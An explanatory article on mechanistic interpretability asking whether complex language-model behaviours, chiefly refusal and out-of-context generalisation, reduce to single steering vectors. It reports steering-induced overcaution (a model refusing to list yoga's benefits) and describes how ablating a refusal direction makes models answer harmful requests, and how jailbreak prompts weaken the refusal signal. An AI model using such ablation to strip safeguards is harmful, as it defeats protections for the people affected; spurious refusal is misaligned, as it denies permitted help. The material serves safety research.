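# Whether complex neural network behaviours reduce to simple mechanistic operations

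## What does it mean to reduce a network's behaviour to a simple operation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour using its internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs. In several of the field's best-known results, researchers can produce or remove a complicated behaviour in a language model with one small change to these numbers, often by adding a single fixed list of numbers (a vector) at one point in the computation. Researchers disagree about whether such a finding explains the behaviour or only provides a way to control it, partly because "explain" and "simple" have several senses.

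In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) took Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, and trained it further on invented scenarios that each offered a risky and a safe option. In one version, the correct answer was always the risky option, though neither option was labelled as risky or safe. The training included no questions about the model's own character, yet the trained model described itself as a risk-taker. Researchers call this kind of far-reaching generalisation out-of-context reasoning. The team then kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a single vector to add at one layer. With that vector, the model did at least as well on the questions about itself as the retrained model.

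The extra training may simply have added "riskiness" to the model. Judging whether it did takes some knowledge of what a layer is and what adding a vector to it does.

### Inside a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers and represents each token as a vector of 5120 numbers.

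Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and sums information from them in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every resulting number (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector, one per token, known as the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, one layer comes to this:

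h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, and attention also uses the streams of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 22 reaches layer 23 in the same way as the output of the model's own parts. This makes adding vectors a natural way to experiment on a transformer.

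The entries of all the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each of which makes the desired next tokens a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset.

### Directions and what one can do with them

Two numbers make an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the arithmetic is the same for 5120. The dot product u · v multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. A vector's length ‖u‖ is the square root of u · u. A direction is a vector of length 1, and the component of an activation h along a direction r is the single number r · h. Cosine similarity compares where two vectors point and ignores how long they are:

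cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. For h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the cosine similarity is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, or 0.014 for d = 5120. A value of 0.5 therefore indicates a strong resemblance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 among three vectors in Gemma 3 12B, each trained on a different kind of prompt cue, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. Another vector from the same paper had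 its effect on other datasets even though it did not point in the same direction as the vectors trained on them, so a low cosine similarity does not rule out a similar effect.

There are two common ways to find a direction for a concept. The first is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

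r = (mean activation on harmful) − (mean activation on harmless)

Dividing the difference in means by its length gives a direction. The alternative is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes w · h + b and predicts that a property is present when the result is positive. Training the probe sets w and b but doesn't change the language model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method and its pitfalls. The two methods can return different directions for the same concept, because the difference in means follows the line between the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe's direction can tilt away from that line if doing so separates the groups better.

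Once a researcher has a direction there are two standard things to do with it. Steering adds a fixed vector v, the steering vector, at a chosen strength α. Directional ablation subtracts whatever component the activation has along r:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (r · h) r

With the numbers above, ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is zero. Adding 3r to h instead gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5. Both operations leave the part of h at right angles to r, (0.8, −0.6), unchanged.

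Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each one by the amount needed to bring its component along the concept's direction to zero. Zero need not be a neutral value. If ordinary prompts have an average component of 1.5, ablation shifts their activations too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that ablation removes all linearly readable information about the concept but does not guarantee that the result lies in a meaningful region of activation space. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation made the output nonsensical.

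### From weights to vectors

Fine-tuning changes matrices, so something has to connect a changed matrix with an added vector. The link is rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can output. LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning behind most of the experiments in this field, freezes each original matrix W and learns only a low-rank addition:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns and the addition has rank k, then B is m by k and A is k by n, so together they hold k(m + n) numbers. For a 5120 by 5120 matrix, a rank-one addition requires training 10,240 numbers, compared with 26.2 million for full fine-tuning.

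At rank one, B is a single column b and A a single row a. The output for an input x becomes

W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

A rank-one update acts as a steering vector with a fixed direction, b, and a strength, a · x, that depends on the input x. Let b = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, −1). An input of (3, 0) gives a strength of 3, so the update adds 3b. An input of (1, 1) gives a strength of 0, so the update adds nothing. If a · x were the same for every input, the update would be a constant steering vector. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to study how training on risky financial advice makes a model misbehave more widely.

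A LoRA update of higher rank can still behave as if it had rank one. To test this, researchers can run the same text through the model with and without the update and subtract the activations, token by token. Wang and colleagues did this with adapters of rank 64, at the output of the layer they had trained. They compared the differences for 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all the pairwise cosine similarities had an absolute value close to 1. This shows that the differences lie along one line, though their length and sign may vary with the token. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same subtraction to models fine-tuned on insecure code and on a word game, and uses the main axis of the differences as a steering vector.

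### Representation, control and mechanism

The statement that fine-tuning "added riskiness" combines three claims. The *representation claim* is that a concept lies along a direction r, so one can read it from r · h, the component of the activations h along r. The *control claim* is that moving activations along this direction changes behaviour. The *mechanism claim* is that the behaviour arises through this movement, either in the unedited network or through the training that produced it.

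If a probe accurately predicts a concept on examples it has never seen, that supports the claim that the network represents the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that such a claim is testable only if it names the model, the place in the network, the feature and the dataset. They also insist on distinguishing between forming a representation and using it. Their paper is titled *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, after the view that networks store concepts as directions.

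A network's activations can contain information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61 per cent.

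Those networks were small by present standards, but the gap also appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, and then deleted small sets of features. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe alone flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. On held-out data, the figures for the first two groups were 12.2 and 8.5 per cent, so the distinction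 between features the probe reads and features the model uses is less sharp than the first results suggest.

The test of a control claim is to steer or ablate and measure the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) identified what successful steering depends on, across 50 concepts and four model families. To a first approximation, the effect of a small push in a given direction is the product of three factors, all of which vary with the prompt: how strongly the later layers respond to movement in that direction, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to gain probability, and whether the push favours those words over others. The effect shrank by 84 per cent when the later layers responded weakly, and by 95 per cent when the context left little room. A badly aligned push could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

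A direction that accurately detects a concept in a network's activations may still be poor for steering that concept, and steering that works on average may fail on a given input. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, discusses inconsistent and counterproductive effects on single examples. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002, effectively zero, between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it.

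Controlling a network's output by editing an activation does not establish how the network normally produces that output. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y. For one kind of prompt x is 1 and for another it is −1, but no later layer responds to x. Later layers do respond to y, but y is always 0 on ordinary prompts. A probe along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) can distinguish the two kinds of prompt because their x values differ. Replacing the component of (−1, 0) along v with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes y from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if v carried the concept. The representation claim holds for v because of x, and the control claim holds because of y, but the unedited network never produces its answer this way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem.

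Evidence for a mechanism claim therefore has to come, at least in part, from the network as it runs by itself. This includes evidence about whether the component along r varies with the behaviour, which parts of the network write it, and which respond to it. Wang and colleagues' subtraction is evidence of this kind because it records what fine-tuning did to the activations, whereas the vector they trained from scratch shows only that one vector would have been enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A successful intervention shows that intervening at a particular place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the place is *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues add that a steerable direction may be only one of several structures through which a model represents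 a concept. They also note that even a correctly identified mechanism does not guarantee control, because an intervention's effect depends on more than whether it targets the right part.

### Necessity, sufficiency and random vectors

The literature relies mostly on two kinds of experiment. A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to an unchanged model produces the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues describe their refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient, but they tested the two claims differently, ablating the direction at every layer and adding it at only one.

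Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a small circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace" using two word vectors, an attention head and a final neuron. (Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another.) Spoiling the word vectors, the head or the neuron breaks the circuit, so each is necessary. When everything is spoiled, restoring the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, but restoring the head's output alone does not, so the head is necessary without being sufficient. Redundancy has the opposite effect. If several parts each carry enough of the signal, any one of them is sufficient and none is necessary, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows for an idealised model. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is therefore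 weak evidence that the ablated part plays no role.

Nadaf ran a fuller set of tests on models that give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad advice about one. The tests used a small set of directions extracted before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced such answers at rates up to 45.4 per cent. But removing them from a model that had already been fine-tuned eliminated only about a third of the harmful answers. The directions were therefore necessary for the behaviour to form, but much less necessary for it to continue. Removing them during training also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the data taught, so it is unclear how specific the effect was.

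Any big enough disturbance can change what a model writes, so researchers repeated each of these tests with a random vector of the same length, or a random bundle of the same size, as a control. In Nadaf's removal test, the rate with random directions stayed at 27.5 per cent, and adding random directions produced no harmful answers.

Comparison with a random vector is a useful control, but a fairly weak one. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output is sensitive to movement in only a few dozen effective directions at a time, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and a random vector mostly misses them. Difference-in-means directions had 90 per cent more of this sensitivity than random ones. Beating a random vector therefore shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but does not show that the direction carries the concept it is named after. Nadaf acknowledges a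 related weakness in that the random bundle matched the real one in size, but not in how much of the model's activity it removed. A direction for another real concept would be a stricter control.

### What "simple" can mean

When people call a mechanism simple, they may mean that it has few dimensions, so that the behaviour depends on one number or a handful at some layer. They may mean that it has few parameters. A steering vector for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 5120 parameters, while the model has about 14 billion, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors come close to full fine-tuning on mathematical problems for nearly all the models tested. Others mean that the operation is linear, so it only adds and scales, with no thresholds or branches. Others mean that it can be described briefly, in a sentence that would let a person predict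 what the model will do.

These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, one of the non-linear cases that Lee and colleagues list. A circle has a short description and needs only two dimensions, but no single direction captures it. A 5120 by 5120 matrix is linear but may have no short description.

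The vectors of Wang and colleagues show the same split within one piece of work. When they converted the vector from a model fine-tuned to play safe into its nearest vocabulary items, several of the top ten were words for caution or reduction, in English and other languages. Vectors from their other tasks gave nothing recognisable. In one task, the model had to learn an unnamed mathematical function, and they repeated the training from different random starting points. Each resulting vector was small and linear, but the vectors had low cosine similarity to one another, so there was no single vector to describe.

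"Add this vector at layer 22" describes only a change to a network. The later layers turn the vector into statements about taking risks, and in an untrained network the same vector would do nothing of interest. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the original model already has a general representation of risk that many of its circuits use, and that training finds a vector pointing towards it. If that is right, the change is simple, but the behaviour still depends on those circuits, which the vector does not describe.

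## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in the residual stream controls this behaviour in every model they tried. This is probably the best-known reduction of a complicated behaviour to a simple operation. Later work has confirmed that refusal is easy to control, but has cast doubt on whether the direction is unique and on what it represents.

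### The original experiments

The team studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at many places in the network, and kept one of the resulting vectors. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten subjects, including fraud, harassment and malware. The unedited models refused nearly all of these requests. When the team ablated that vector's direction, the models refused less often and produced answers that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe.

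The test of sufficiency used 100 harmless requests that the models normally answer. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These results are good evidence for the control claim. They are weaker evidence about how an unedited model comes to refuse, partly because the team picked each vector for its effect on refusal when added or removed. The data also don't settle what the vector represents. The team kept only harmful requests that the model was likely to refuse and harmless ones that it was likely to answer, so the two groups differed in both harm and refusal, and a difference in means cannot separate the two. In the yoga example, the vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the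 model then wrote a plausible excuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a simple name, and they use "refusal direction" to describe what it does.

### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues reported one direction per model because their method selected one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained vectors to control refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged, rather than averaging activations. They found cone-shaped regions of directions that met both conditions.

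To build a cone, take N directions b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another. The cone contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The rule against negative weights is there because moving backwards along a refusal direction should weaken refusal. A one-dimensional cone is a single ray, which is the case that Arditi and colleagues described.

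The team drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest of the sampled directions did worse as the number of dimensions grew, so the claim that every direction in a cone mediates refusal is a little too strong. In the Qwen2.5 family, this decline was faster in small models than in large ones. They suggest that a wider residual stream (5120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1536 in the 1.5-billion one) has room for more distinct refusal directions.

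One mechanism can produce a refusal cone with several dimensions, so a five-dimensional cone does not have to reflect five mechanisms. Suppose harmful requests give the activation (1, 1), harmless ones give (0, 0), and a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the sum of the two numbers exceeds 1.5. Ablating either number on a harmful request reduces the sum to 1, so the refusal disappears. Adding 2 to either number on a harmless request raises the sum to 2 and triggers a refusal. Every direction between the two axes also removes the refusal when ablated and triggers one when added at the same size. This network therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the later layer uses only one number, the sum.

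Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a stricter test of whether directions are separate. If two directions r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged, but only at that point in the network. A later layer can respond to the component along v and write its output along r, so removing v early may still change the component along r later. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

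They therefore call two directions *representationally independent* if ablating one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged, at every layer l:

cos(h_l, r) = cos(h_l with v ablated, r)

The same must hold with r and v swapped. Unlike orthogonality, representational independence depends on the network between the layers as well as on the two vectors, so checking it requires running the model with and without each ablation.

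Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal better than random vectors did, though each new direction was weaker than the ones before it. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The paper concludes that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

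That conclusion is stronger than the tests support. In the two-number example, ablating one number does not affect the other, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one, but a single later computation uses them both. The experiments do show that no single vector carries the whole signal. The paper also notes that all its directions were trained on the same target responses, which may have kept it from finding mechanisms that differ more.

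### Eleven kinds of refusal

All this work concerned harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the models lack, or treat them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 requests of one kind and on 32 benign requests.

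In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest were about zero, between some safety categories and incomplete requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the spread. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests.

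Subject matter explains little of it either. Each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and the team also rewrote requests to keep the subject but change the reason for refusing. They rebuilt a safety direction from requests rewritten to ask for something the model cannot do. Steering Gemma along this direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's own limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Other rewritings had smaller effects, and two of the six had none.

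The team then steered the models along each direction. At high strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful requests and nearly as large a share of benign ones. The team describes this as a single control knob. The effects were less similar at 60 per cent of full strength, where the safety and content directions made Gemma refuse at least 96 per cent of benign requests and the other four made it refuse between 47 and 71 per cent. Qwen-7B had one exception. The direction for incomplete requests left its refusal rates at about 50 per cent, the starting rate set by the design of the test set.

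The directions differed most in the form of refusal they produced. The team asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and could not act in the physical world. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it could not understand the question. Across 25 harmful requests, every refusal under the first direction cited the model's nature or limits, and 76 per cent of the responses under the second treated the request as unclear. In Llama and Qwen, the form of refusal was less closely tied to the direction, and the first direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

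The effects of ablation varied more across request types than those of steering. After one safety-derived direction was removed, Gemma no longer refused requests about crimes or hate speech, but it still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests of the four non-safety kinds. It had refused all of these requests before ablation, so the safety direction accounted for half or more of the non-safety refusals, and the rest must depend on something else.

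The result also depended heavily on how the team estimated the direction. Ablating any one of the 11 separate directions in Gemma removed at most 14 per cent of refusals, and ablating the one for general safety requests removed only 2 per cent. Hardly any of the directions was necessary for refusal in this model, although nearly all were sufficient to cause it.

To find out what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked the 16,384 features at one layer of Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. 893 features appeared in the top 1000 for all 11 kinds. Others were specific to a few kinds, such as features for harassment or for media that the model cannot process. A direction built from only ten features per kind reproduced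 the steering effect. They conclude that refusal has a shared core, which affects whether the model refuses, and a tail of specialised features, which affect how it refuses.

The overlap of 893 features probably overstates the size of the core. The team compared ten of the 11 kinds with the same pool of benign requests, which makes the lists more similar. When the team steered with more than about ten features, the lower-ranked ones mainly added noise, so many of the shared features may have little to do with refusing.

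*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a shared part. It uses 213 sets of four requests with nearly the same wording. One request in each set was impossible to answer, for instance because it concerned an invented person. Another was unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. This matching removes most differences other than the reason for refusing. The directions for the two types of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most alike. But a probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The paper proposes that the network first settles on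 refusing and then specifies the reason in later layers.

### How one control can sit on a structured mechanism

A little algebra shows why steering and ablation gave Joad and colleagues such different results. Suppose that later layers trigger a refusal when an activation's component along a shared direction s is large enough. Each kind of refusal has its own direction r, whose cosine similarity with s is c. Adding αr to an activation raises its component along s by αc. If c is positive, a large enough α will always trigger a refusal, and a smaller c only means that α has to be larger. The part of r at right angles to s can affect the wording of the refusal.

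Ablation behaves differently. If a harmful request puts a component of size m along s, and nothing at right angles to it, removing r leaves

m − mc² = m(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, steering along r needs only twice the strength of steering along s, but ablating r leaves 75 per cent of the signal. With c = 0.9, ablation leaves 19 per cent. A direction that is only moderately similar to the shared one can therefore be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. This model is simplified, and the directions in real networks need not share exactly one component. But it matches the main pattern in Gemma, including the higher steering strengths that the non-safety directions needed.

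Refusal appears to be controlled by a single direction partly because of how it is measured. Each request is scored only as refused or not, and the refusal rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so directions with quite different effects inside the network get the same score once each is strong enough.

The control claim is the best supported of the three. In many models, and by several methods, moving activations along one direction changes whether the model refuses. But the word "single" is inaccurate, because many different directions have this effect.

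### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If the direction represents a concept, that concept could be harm or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by including harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that a chat system adds to show that the request has ended.

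Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same requests lay closer to harmless ones that the model accepted. The team took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides.

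Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so steering on ordinary requests cannot distinguish the two. The team instead gave the model a request, such as how to make a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. An unedited model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

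The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because a vector that promotes refusal words might hide a change in the model's assessment of how harmful the request is. A harmful request is a better test, because the correct answer is then "Certainly" and a stronger assessment of harm would push the model towards it. The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" instead.

The distinction can help detect harmful requests. Some prompts designed to get around a model's refusals weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place, so a detector built on the harm signal can still catch them. Zhao and colleagues reported that such a detector in Qwen2 was 75 per cent accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to spot unsafe content.

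It is still unclear whether the usual difference in means represents harm or refusal. Joad and colleagues compared benign requests that Gemma wrongly refused with benign requests that it answered. If the usual direction represented refusal itself, this comparison should have produced a similar direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.10, which suggests that in Gemma the usual direction has more to do with harm. Zhao and colleagues worked with Llama and Qwen models, so the answer may depend on the model.

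In some cases the direction may represent something more superficial than either concept. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits a small model's refusal direction into several features and traces the causal effect to one, which produces the first word of the refusal, typically "As". Arditi and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by leaving out the last fifth of each network's layers.

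The mechanism claim, that refusal arises through movement along this one direction, has the least support. The evidence suggests that the network first detects harm and later produces a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing features for harm also suppressed separate features for refusal and made words of refusal less likely. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and is largest in the late layers. These findings are compatible because a later layer can respond to one direction and write along another.

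Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what the decision to refuse depends on in OLMo-3, an open model, by copying increasingly large parts of its representation of moral content from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying more of the representation transferred more of the model's moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing at the level that a single harm direction had already reached. About three quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral representation. The pattern may not be general, because Llama-3.1-8B appeared to use broader moral content.

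Applying the same contrast between requests to a version of OLMo-3 saved before any chat training gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the final model's refusal direction. Most of the refusal direction therefore seems to have formed during chat training, whereas the model already represented moral content beforehand.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a direction for the model's persona also affects whether the refusal signal leads to a refusal. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction and acts in later layers.

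## Does surprising generalisation after fine-tuning come from one added vector?

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that the training data never shows. For example, Gemma 3 12B learned to pick risky options and then described itself as a risk-taker. Wang and colleagues argue that in many such cases, fine-tuning in effect adds a constant steering vector that pushes the model towards a general concept, which then affects its answers to many other questions.

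### The standard tasks

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. Some cases combine two known facts, as when a model immediately names the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. The cases that Wang and colleagues studied are inductive, meaning that the model learns what many separate observations in its training have in common.

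*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) formally defines inductive out-of-context reasoning. The training documents and test questions both depend on a hidden fact z, but the questions take a different form and the prompt contains none of the training documents. A model can therefore do well on the test only if it has learned z during training.

In their Locations task, z is the identity of a city. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training data did not include the fact that City 50337 was Paris. When asked which city such a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. In their Functions task, each training example gave an output of a function with a meaningless six-letter name. The models could then write Python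 definitions for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones that multiply and add.

The risk task comes from a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues. *Interim Research Report Mechanisms of Awareness*, an earlier account of the Gemma experiments, gives an example in which the model has to choose between an internet meme that is certain to get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. It has to reply with a single letter.

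Treutlein and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could not look inside the models. Wang and colleagues repeated the three tasks on Gemma 3 12B, where they could. (They also tried a fourth task with a hidden trigger, on which no method produced the out-of-context generalisation.)

### One layer or all of them

The team applied LoRA only to the MLPs. One version adapted all the MLP matrices in every layer, and the other adapted only the MLP's output matrix in a single layer.

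On the risk task, training a single layer worked as well as training all of them, provided the layer was roughly between the 20th and the 30th. On the function and city tasks, training a single layer worked better. Training all the layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task, whereas training layer 2 alone let the model describe the function 3x + 2, and training layer 15 alone gave it some ability to identify Tokyo. The Tokyo result held only for a narrow band of middle layers.

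Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-layer adapter did better because it was less prone to overfitting. Later work suggests that it also matters where in the network the new information ends up. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. In a separate conversation, the team asked the model to state these preferences as numbers. When they had trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it chose well but could not report the preferences accurately. It reported them much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and the smaller number of trained parameters did not account for the improvement.

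Atkinson and colleagues think the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use the new information only if it is stored in an early enough layer. This would fit the Functions results, where late layers did badly. Suppose the circuit for describing a function reads the residual stream at layer 10. A change at layer 30 can correct the function's predicted outputs but is too late to affect the description. Training all layers allows the model to store the function early but doesn't reward it for doing so, because the training data tests only the outputs.

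The Gemma results are limited in what they can explain because training all layers often failed. People normally fine-tune many layers at once, and Treutlein and colleagues got their original results through a service whose method they could not see. But Wang and colleagues measured the added vectors in single-layer adapters. On two of the three tasks, training all layers, their closest equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, produced hardly any of the generalisation they wanted to explain.

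### From an adapter to a vector

The single-layer result is still striking, because each adapter could have written along 64 directions, yet the differences it made lay almost exactly along one line. The absolute cosine similarities don't show whether those differences also had a constant length and sign, as a steering vector would. For the risk task, the interim report describes the signed cosine similarities for a rank-4 adapter at layer 22 on a passage about poetry of about 90 tokens. They were close to 1 for every token except the first, so the adapter pushed in the same direction at almost every token, though the strength of the push may have varied.

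A more direct test is to replace the adapter with a constant vector. The team extracted one in two ways from the differences Δ₁, …, Δ₂₀ at 20 tokens. One method takes their first principal component, the line along which they vary most. The other scales each difference to length 1 and averages:

u = mean of Δᵢ / ‖Δᵢ‖

In both cases, the vector's strength is the average component of the differences along its direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter at some early layers, but they varied more between training runs and generalised less well overall. They may do worse because a constant vector can't act more strongly on some tokens than others, as the adapter did, or because they leave out the small part of the adapter's output that lay outside that direction. The vector captures most of what the adapter does in the best cases and noticeably less in others.

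The vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. Since nothing else in the model changed, the original network must already have contained everything needed to turn the vector into a description of a function or a statement about risk.

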